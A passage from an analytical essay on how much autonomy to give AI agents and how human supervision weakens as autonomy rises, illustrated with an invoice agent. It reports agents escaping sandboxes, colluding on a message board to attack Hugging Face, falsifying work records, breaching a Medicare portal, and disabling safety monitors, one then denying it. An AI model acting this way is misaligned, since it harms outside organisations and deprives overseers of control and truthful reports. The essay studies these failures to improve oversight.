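So far the company has decided when the agent must ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examine whether an agent would have a reason of its own to let a person stop it. They describe a game between a human and a robot that is trying to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off. The human's payoffs, which are also the robot's, are:

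| Robot's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A human who judges perfectly lets the robot proceed when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Acting at once is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Replacing negative values with zero can't lower an average, and the result can't be negative, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

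Suppose the invoice agent estimates a 90% chance that paying now will gain the company €10 and a 10% chance that it will lose €40. Paying now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = €5. Waiting for the clerk has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = €9, because the clerk stops the bad payment. Waiting is free in the game, but here the agent should still ask if the clerk's answer costs less than the €4 difference.

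Waiting helps because the human's decision depends on the value of the action. If someone switched the robot off at random, waiting would never beat the better of its other two options. Waiting for a clerk who approves everything is worth exactly as much as acting.

Real people fall between these extremes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. If the clerk in the payment example chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the payment is good or bad, waiting is worth 9 − 13e. The agent does better by acting alone only if the clerk is wrong more than 31% of the time. The more certain an agent is, the more reliable its supervisor must be for asking to be worthwhile. If the agent is 99% sure that the payment is good instead of 90%, the limit drops to about 4%.

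The value of waiting also depends on which mistakes the supervisor makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Under their formula, with a moderate amount of error, the clerk would wrongly stop the €10 payment about 27% of the time but let the €40 loss through only about 2% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about €6.50, still more than acting alone.

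For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula for the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets an action of value U proceed, and π′ is its slope, which is steep when the human responds strongly to differences in value. P(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the human's judgement. The second is the loss from being overruled, which is large when the robot has a good reason for its preferred choice.

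An agent designed to be as unsure as possible would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding more uncertainty reduces that value more when the agent has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the right level of uncertainty as a fine balance. An overconfident agent has too little reason to accept correction, and one that is too unsure keeps asking and gets little done.

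The result comes from a very simple model in which the robot makes one decision and the human's response is its only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. The theorem also assumes that the robot has the same goals as the human, which developers can't take for granted in agents built on language models. The comparison of options still applies to the invoice agent. A good supervisor's answer is worth having even when the agent is fairly confident, and the level of confidence at which asking is no longer worthwhile depends on the supervisor as well as the agent.

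### Autonomy decision by decision

The quantities in these calculations differ from one decision to the next, even within a single invoice. An agent with the same level of autonomy at every step will therefore ask too many questions about some steps or too few about others. MIT's Center for Information Systems Research uses a matrix to classify decisions by their impact and how structured they are. For its project *Decision Rights, Autonomy, and Value in the Agentic AI Enterprise*, the center is interviewing executives to find out which classes of decisions should be left to agents. It describes the existing evidence as limited.

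The two dimensions correspond fairly well to L and p in the inequality for asking. A high-impact decision has a large L, and a structured decision usually has a higher p because its rules are clear. The table below applies this to four of the invoice agent's decisions, using illustrative figures and the same review as before. The review costs €2 and catches 90% of errors, so it pays for itself when the expected loss without it is above about €2.20.

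| Decision | Impact | Structure | Probability of being right | Loss from an error | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the archive | Low | High | 95% | €1 | €0.05 | Act |
| Word a routine question to a supplier | Low | Low | 90% | €10 | €1 | Act |
| Release a payment | High | High | 99% | €500 | €5 | Ask |
| Accept substitute goods | High | Low | 80% | €200 | €40 | Ask |

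The agent is right most often about releasing payments, yet that decision needs a review and the wording of a question doesn't. Choosing which decisions to review by how accurate the agent is would therefore have given the wrong answer.

The table also suggests that a limit on the size of a payment is a crude safeguard. If the agent gets 99% of payments right, a review is worth its cost when an error would cost more than about €220. The chair invoice was for €5,000, but only €200 of it was in doubt. If a €300 payment went to the wrong account, all of it could be lost. The head of accounts would do better to base the limit on the amount in dispute and to require approval for any payment to a new account.

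According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the management researcher Michael Schrage proposes writing down which decisions an agent may make alone and which it must refer to a person, in what he calls an "Agent Charter". He also proposes a "Reflective Escrow", which holds each referred decision and the reasons for it until someone has looked at both. His proposal is theoretical, but seeing the reasons could well help a reviewer catch more errors, such as a claim based on an incomplete search.

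### Where to put the checkpoints

Judging each decision separately can lead to too many reviews when the decisions follow one another. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps, each of which a firm can give to a person or to AI. When AI performs several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result, and if it is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain. If checking the last step takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected human time is

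t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

Each additional step makes the chain more likely to fail but adds no further check. In one of their examples, the times are as follows:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check the AI's result | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is judged separately, a person should do the first two and AI only the third, at a total cost of 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 ≈ 35.4. If AI does all three and a person checks only the final result, the cost is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 15.6. The AI usually fails at the second step, but if a person did that step, the long first step would go back to a person too.

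The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If they alternate, the firm does best to use no AI at all, at a cost of 28. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the cost falls to about 24. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues find in data on how people use AI at work that AI-performed steps appear next to one another far more often than chance would produce, and that a step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do. These patterns indicate that people already group steps for AI, but they don't show how much people gain by it.

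The model assumes that a failed attempt wastes only the time needed to check it. In the three-step example, the chain fails almost three times for every success. If each failure also did damage worth more than about seven units of time, the firm would be better off with the original arrangement. The model also assumes that failures are independent, so repeating the chain eventually works. METR's results suggest that an agent fails every time on some tasks, so a company should limit the number of attempts before a person takes over. Finally, the model assumes that the person at the end recognises every wrong result.

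These assumptions are reasonable while an agent only searches, reads and drafts, since a bad draft can be discarded. They no longer hold once it makes a payment or sends a claim, which is a good reason to end a chain just before the first step that nobody can undo. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Horton and Peyman Shahidi found that work is most efficient when tasks are grouped, with human input at the start and the end. For the invoice agent, input at the start could settle what the company wants, such as whether it accepts substitute goods, and input at the end could catch factual mistakes.

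Suppose the agent takes eight steps to prepare a payment, each right 99% of the time, and an error costs €500. Without a review, the expected loss is about €39. One review before the payment costs €2 and cuts the expected loss to about €4. Reviewing all eight steps would cost €14 more and save at most the remaining €4.

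## How supervision changes as autonomy rises

A review before each payment is worth its €2 because the clerk catches 90% of the errors. Companies often grant an agent autonomy on the assumption that a person will catch its errors, but the share that person catches depends on how much the agent does. As the agent does more, its supervisor steps in less often and gets less practice. She also knows less about each case, gets used to clicking "approve", and finds mistakes later, when they are harder to undo.

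### The work left for the operator

Researchers noticed much of this in people supervising industrial plants and aircraft, long before language models existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers who consider operators unreliable still leave them the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

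Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer uses. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth. Bainbridge argued that after long monitoring, the experienced operator may be a beginner again, and has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they use often. She mentioned a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. An accounts department could have the same problem once the clerks who used to settle exceptions themselves retire.

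Supervisors also lose track of the current situation. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this. When the invoice agent passes a case to a clerk after twelve steps, she has to read its searches and e-mails before she can judge the case, or trust its summary.

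Operators can't realistically watch an automated system closely all day. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer decides faster and considers more factors than a person can, the operator also can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

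### Better routine work, worse recovery

Later experiments tested parts of this argument. A 2014 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch combined 18 of these experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means more automation always went with more of the outcome, and −1 means it always went with less.

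| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person takes over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. The results for workload and awareness varied between experiments. The loss of awareness only just reached statistical significance, and the reduction in workload narrowly missed it. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) compares the pattern to felling trees, where taller trees fall harder.

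The loss was greatest when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, the second and third of the four stages of automation. Across that boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, although this figure comes from only two experiments. The researchers think that choosing the action helps people keep track of the situation. If they are right, a clerk who gets the delivery note from the agent and decides what to pay will stay more alert than one who gets a finished payment to approve.

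Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and ranks don't measure the size of the effects. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning therefore tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. They found no support for the trade-off, and on their measure the operators' awareness improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve failed in the simulation but the support system kept working, so the study didn't test what happens when automation fails. They also pointed out that the operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. They concede that it is still unclear whether the effect occurs in complex workplaces.

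These experiments may even be too optimistic a guide to AI agents. In them, the automation broke down completely, and people then had to do the task by hand. But when the invoice agent misreads a delivery note, it keeps working and produces a payment that looks like any other. In early interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how programmers oversee coding agents, participants often decided whether to check further based on whether the program visibly worked.

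### Approval by habit

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they can be critical when there is more to judge.

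The same article describes a more informative experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had a commercial interest in them. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose.

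People did much better in another experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When an agent asked them about each action, they stopped about 60% of those that went further than they should have, approving 96 of 238. The gap between 14% and 60% suggests that the share of errors people catch depends heavily on the task and setting, so a company can't assume a figure.

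Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore be a sign of fatigue rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

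Attackers could exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Errors that surface late

An agent that doesn't stop after each step can build on a mistake before anyone sees it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, describes how an agent can carry an incorrect picture of the situation into its later actions. Sometimes the failure is visible but happens too fast for anyone to react. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

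An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until, as Bainbridge described, the fault grows too large to control. She recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Suppose the invoice agent wrongly records the four successor chairs as missing, claims a credit and closes the case. The records now agree, so the next routine check finds nothing wrong. The company may learn of the mistake only when the supplier complains weeks later. By then, the agent may have made the same mistake with other substitute deliveries.

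### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision of Claude Code varies with users' experience in real-world use. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

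Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise rather than neglect. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), which supports this interpretation. But another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users also have longer turns, interrupting 9% of them could mean they interrupt less often per action than new users do. The study doesn't measure what share of errors either group caught.

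Harder work also got less supervision. People were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, but in only 67% of the most complex ones. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for this by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not ask at the right moments. The data cover one company's models and mostly software work, and Claude itself classified them.

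### More changes than people can review

Supervision can also weaken because there is too much to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before the company adopts them.

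| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. About 65 of these had a written human comment, up from 39, and no person had reviewed about 99 of them, up from 11. Reviewers were doing more work than before, but the share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39% to about 21%.

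A developer's AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than the same developer's other changes in the same month, so the thinner review seems to come from the total volume of changes rather than from leniency towards AI. Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and that the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with AI. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that very active contributors accounted for it.

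The company may still have benefited overall. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures miss many defects and any code that will be hard to maintain. Developers also chose how much to use AI, and the company was an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on AI spending. The study shows that supervision can decline quickly while the metric that management tracks improves, but it is still unknown whether the reduced supervision did any harm.

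### What a weaker review is worth

In the earlier calculation of whether an agent should act or ask, the agent was right 98% of the time, a right decision was worth €10, an error cost €500 and a review cost €2. The table shows what happens to the expected value of a decision if only the clerk's attention changes:

| Share of errors the clerk catches | Asking first | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €6.80 | −€0.20 |
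| 30% | €0.80 | −€0.20 |
| 10% | −€1.20 | −€0.20 |

If clerks catch only 30%, most of the benefit is gone. At 10%, the review costs more than it saves, and the company loses money whether the agent asks or not, so it should stop delegating these decisions. If clerks caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, asking would lose about €0.84.

These figures assume that the clerk spends three minutes on each review. If she clicks "approve" after ten seconds, the review costs about 11 cents, and asking yields about €0.70 even though she catches only 10% of errors. Approval by habit is therefore slightly better than no review. The danger is that the head of accounts set the agent's limits believing that the clerk catches 90% of errors, and may raise them further because she rejects so few payments.

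Improving an agent can even make results worse if people then catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a new model halves the agent's error rate from 2% to 1%, but the clerk, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches 30% of errors instead of 90%. The share of decisions that are wrong and get past her rises from 0.2% to 0.7%. No study has measured this particular decline in review for invoices, but a company that doesn't track how well people review could lose by improving its agent.

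### Who gets the blame

Autonomy may also change who people hold responsible for a mistake. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money. In one version the user ordered the hacking. In another the user asked only for money and the AI chose how to get it, and in a third the AI chose the goal as well. Participants rated the blame from 0 to 100:

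| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the user less and the AI more once the AI chose the means, and blame hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal. Ratings of who caused the harm followed the same pattern. When the story included the AI's developer, participants rated the user as less of a cause but did not lower their rating of the AI.

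Part of the shift has little to do with autonomy, because the user in the first version ordered a crime and the users in the others didn't. Nobody in these versions reviews the AI's actions, so the experiment can't show how people would judge a clerk who approved a wrong payment. It does suggest a risk with agents that choose their own means, as the invoice agent does, because people who feel that an agent's mistakes are not really theirs have less reason to check its work, even though the company still bears the loss. Carro and Lagnado did not test whether people actually check less.

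Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An agent that settles supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but systems that screen job applicants generally do. The article addresses the right problem, but knowing about approval by habit doesn't prevent it, and reviewers with every power the law requires could still catch only a tenth of the errors.

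### Ways to restore supervision

Many designers hope that better interfaces will help. According to slides published by NASA, making a system's workings more transparent can reduce the problems that occur when highly automated systems fail. The evidence for AI agents is less encouraging. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small errors with large effects when they had a detailed list of the agent's steps. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. That added confidence could make reviewers less careful the next time.

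Letting people write rules in advance did not help either. In an early analysis of 94 participants in the permission experiment, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those the agent asked for permission each time.

Automated checks have the strongest results so far. When Anthropic ran its automatic check on the dangerous commands from its experiment, the check blocked 89.0%. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. If a check for invoices worked equally well and cost almost nothing, each decision would be worth about €8.70, more than with an attentive clerk.

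A check for invoices might not work as well, though. Anthropic's version screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A similar check could detect a payment to an unfamiliar bank account, but it wouldn't show whether the ordering department accepts the successor chairs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Bainbridge also asked who notices when an alarm system stops working, and the same question applies to automated checks.

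People can also review fewer cases more carefully. If the agent settles 60 exceptions a month and a clerk carefully reviews ten at random, catching 90% of the errors in them, she will find about 15% of all errors, compared with 10% if she looks at all 60 and catches one error in ten. She will do much better if the agent can flag the ten doubtful cases for her.

To know whether any of this works, the company has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. An agent that is right 98% of the time makes only one or two mistakes in 60 decisions, too few to judge a clerk by. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in the agent's output and recording whether the reviewer finds them. With ten planted errors a month, a clerk who catches 90% would find about nine and one who catches 30% would find about three, a difference the company would notice quickly. Bainbridge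 warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The company can avoid some of that loss of trust by telling the clerk afterwards which errors it planted.

The same paper recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, much as Bainbridge wanted operators to control the plant by hand briefly in every shift. If clerks settled ten of the 60 exceptions themselves at 20 minutes each, the company would lose a little over three of the 20 hours the agent saves each month. Bainbridge expected that keeping people in practice would take the most effort for the most successful systems, since their operators hardly ever need to step in.

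## When a system pursues its goal beyond what was authorised

Suppose the head of accounts tells an agent to bring the number of open mismatches between invoices and purchase orders down to zero. A supplier then bills 100 chairs at €55 each instead of the agreed €50. An invoice passes if its price is no higher than the price on the order, so the agent can either persuade the supplier to correct the invoice or raise the price on the order to €55. Editing the order takes one step and always works, but the company then pays €500 too much. A clerk who reviews the payment will find nothing wrong, because she compares the invoice with the order the agent has changed.

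The head of accounts never told the agent to leave purchase orders alone. It didn't occur to her, because her clerks already know that an order records what the company agreed to pay. A script wouldn't have changed the order, since nobody had written that step. An agent that chooses its own steps may choose one that breaks a limit its instructions assumed but didn't state. A language model has probably learned in training that accountants don't rewrite orders, so it will often respect the limit, but the company can't be sure it will.

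### Satisfying the words of a goal

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a stated objective without achieving what its author wanted. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the objective is a score in training or testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the well-known example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course.

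The invoice agent's options show how the wrong choice can score highest. In this hypothetical example, the supplier corrects the invoice 80% of the time, while a clerk recovers the money 90% of the time but takes 20 minutes, at a cost of about €13.

| What the agent does | Mismatches it closes | Average gain for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the order | 100% | €0 |
| Writes to the supplier | 80% | €400 |
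| Passes the case to a clerk | 0% | €437 |

The score ranks the three options in exactly the opposite order from the company's interests.

A company can expect a better model to make fewer errors of fact and planning, but specification gaming involves neither. A more capable agent may find more ways to satisfy the score, and OpenAI reports that the reward hacks it observes have become more complex as its models have improved.

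If the company forbids edits to purchase orders, the agent might instead widen the price tolerance in the matching software or reclassify the invoice as one that needs no order. The head of accounts can forbid only the steps she thinks of. She also can't forbid all changes to records, because some are right, such as the agent's correction of the goods receipt for the four successor chairs. Access controls can block a type of change, but they usually can't check whether a particular change corrects a record, as that one did, or falsifies it, as raising the price on the order does.

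Some steps, which researchers call instrumentally useful, help with almost any goal. Access to more systems, for example, would help an agent settle invoices or book flights. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that resources, continued operation and freedom of action can therefore become valuable to a system even if none of them is its final goal. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, so a capable AI won't necessarily seek power.

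### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and should have had no contact with the internet or with one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face.

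Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had a task that was impossible to solve in the required way. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but expected an automatic scorer to read the records of their work and reject those answers. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

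OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, though it agrees that many kept going because of the scorer. Its version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the agents gained nothing from the attack, even in their scores.

Nobody had stated the limit in the invoice example, but the instructions for ExploitGym did tell the agents which weakness to use and warned that other approaches would fail. Some agents also noted in their reasoning that an attack on another company was probably unauthorised. One of them stopped, then treated another agent's "GO" on the message board as authorisation and continued. In effect, an agent with no right to attack Hugging Face had given another agent permission to do so. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents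 active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

OpenAI identifies four patterns behind this behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Training may also have contributed. During one run, the model increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training reinforced this.

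The agents also took steps that could help them reach their goals. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group. Others looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified results. All of the falsifications they found were small tests. The agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people, but people who supervise agents rely on the same kind of record.

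Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They can't rule out that these agents misled them. Fortune (2026) also notes that OpenAI set the terms of the review, which covered roughly one week.

### Oversteps in ordinary work

An agent can also go too far on an everyday research task. In June, someone at OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

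The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI's delay in reporting the break-in is more worrying. Its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but the company didn't e-mail the Australian authorities until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The authorities' staff noticed the e-mail a day later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without that e-mail.

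Two cases in October came from ordinary programming work inside OpenAI. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes an agent that was repairing a testing system and had been told not to send any messages on the company's chat application. The agent took this as permission to switch off safety alerts for the security team. Whoever wrote the instruction presumably wanted to avoid bothering colleagues and didn't think of the alerts.

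Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. This is harder to explain as an overly literal reading of an instruction. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still assessing whether its models have a general tendency to avoid monitoring, and did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

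### Oversteps in faulty tests

Other incidents happened because a test was less isolated than its designers thought. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations. OpenAI described a similar case at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The fictional target of one exercise happened to share a name with a real website, and the test environment had internet access by mistake. The model attacked the real site as though it were part of the exercise. The attack was unauthorised, but it was not specification gaming, because the model was doing what the test's designers wanted, but to the wrong target.

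The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unintended activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Calculating how often the agents overstepped would also require knowing how many tasks they carried out. Even if they overstepped in only one in a million tasks, a billion tasks would produce 1,000 incidents to explain.

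The conditions in many of these cases made an overstep more likely than it would be in an office. The July agents had been told to hack something, often had no legitimate way to succeed, and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later found that the frequency with which a model attacked the surrounding systems during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This ratio comes from the company's own measurement on one set of tasks, and does not show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

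The number of known cases could equally be too low, because it depends on how hard companies look and what they publish. According to Information Age, OpenAI said the week before the Australian hearing that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day reviewing data about possible incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first disclosures under a new reporting framework in September. Before that, Fortune reported that outside researchers had found agents using a German wiki as a message board. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had probably noticed and shut the agents down, apparently without disclosing it.

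A company that wants to know how often its agent oversteps therefore has to look for oversteps directly. For the invoice agent, it could compare each month's purchase orders with copies made before the agent started work on them. Counting unpaid invoices or supplier complaints wouldn't help, since a supplier who has been overpaid by €500 has little reason to complain.

### Permissions and supervision

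Engineers may object that these were failures of permissions and had little to do with autonomy. An invoice agent whose account can't edit purchase orders won't edit them, even without supervision. The model in Irregular's test could not have attacked a real website without an internet connection. Action scope is separate from autonomy, and in several of these cases the scope was clearly wider than anyone intended.

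The objection is right that unnecessary permissions should be removed first, since removing one is easy and takes none of the clerks' time. But permissions have to be set correctly in advance, and an agent that is free to choose its means may try anything that might work. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents still found weaknesses that nobody had known about and that a script running there would never have looked for.

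Autonomy also affects whether anyone sees a wrong step in time. Suppose a wrong permission lets the invoice agent raise the price on five orders a month, and each change costs the company €500. The company loses nothing if a clerk has to approve every changed order and does so attentively, €2,500 if someone finds the changes at the end of the month, and €30,000 if the auditors find them after a year.

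OpenAI's own analysis supports this. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning didn't cover the July tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first gained control of Hugging Face servers.

Seeing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone stops it. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Supervision works only if the person who sees what an agent is doing knows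 that it is forbidden and can stop the agent or quickly reach someone who can.

### From incidents to catastrophe

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major one and suggested it might be the last. They are worried about outcomes much worse than a leaked dataset, such as people losing control of AI systems altogether.

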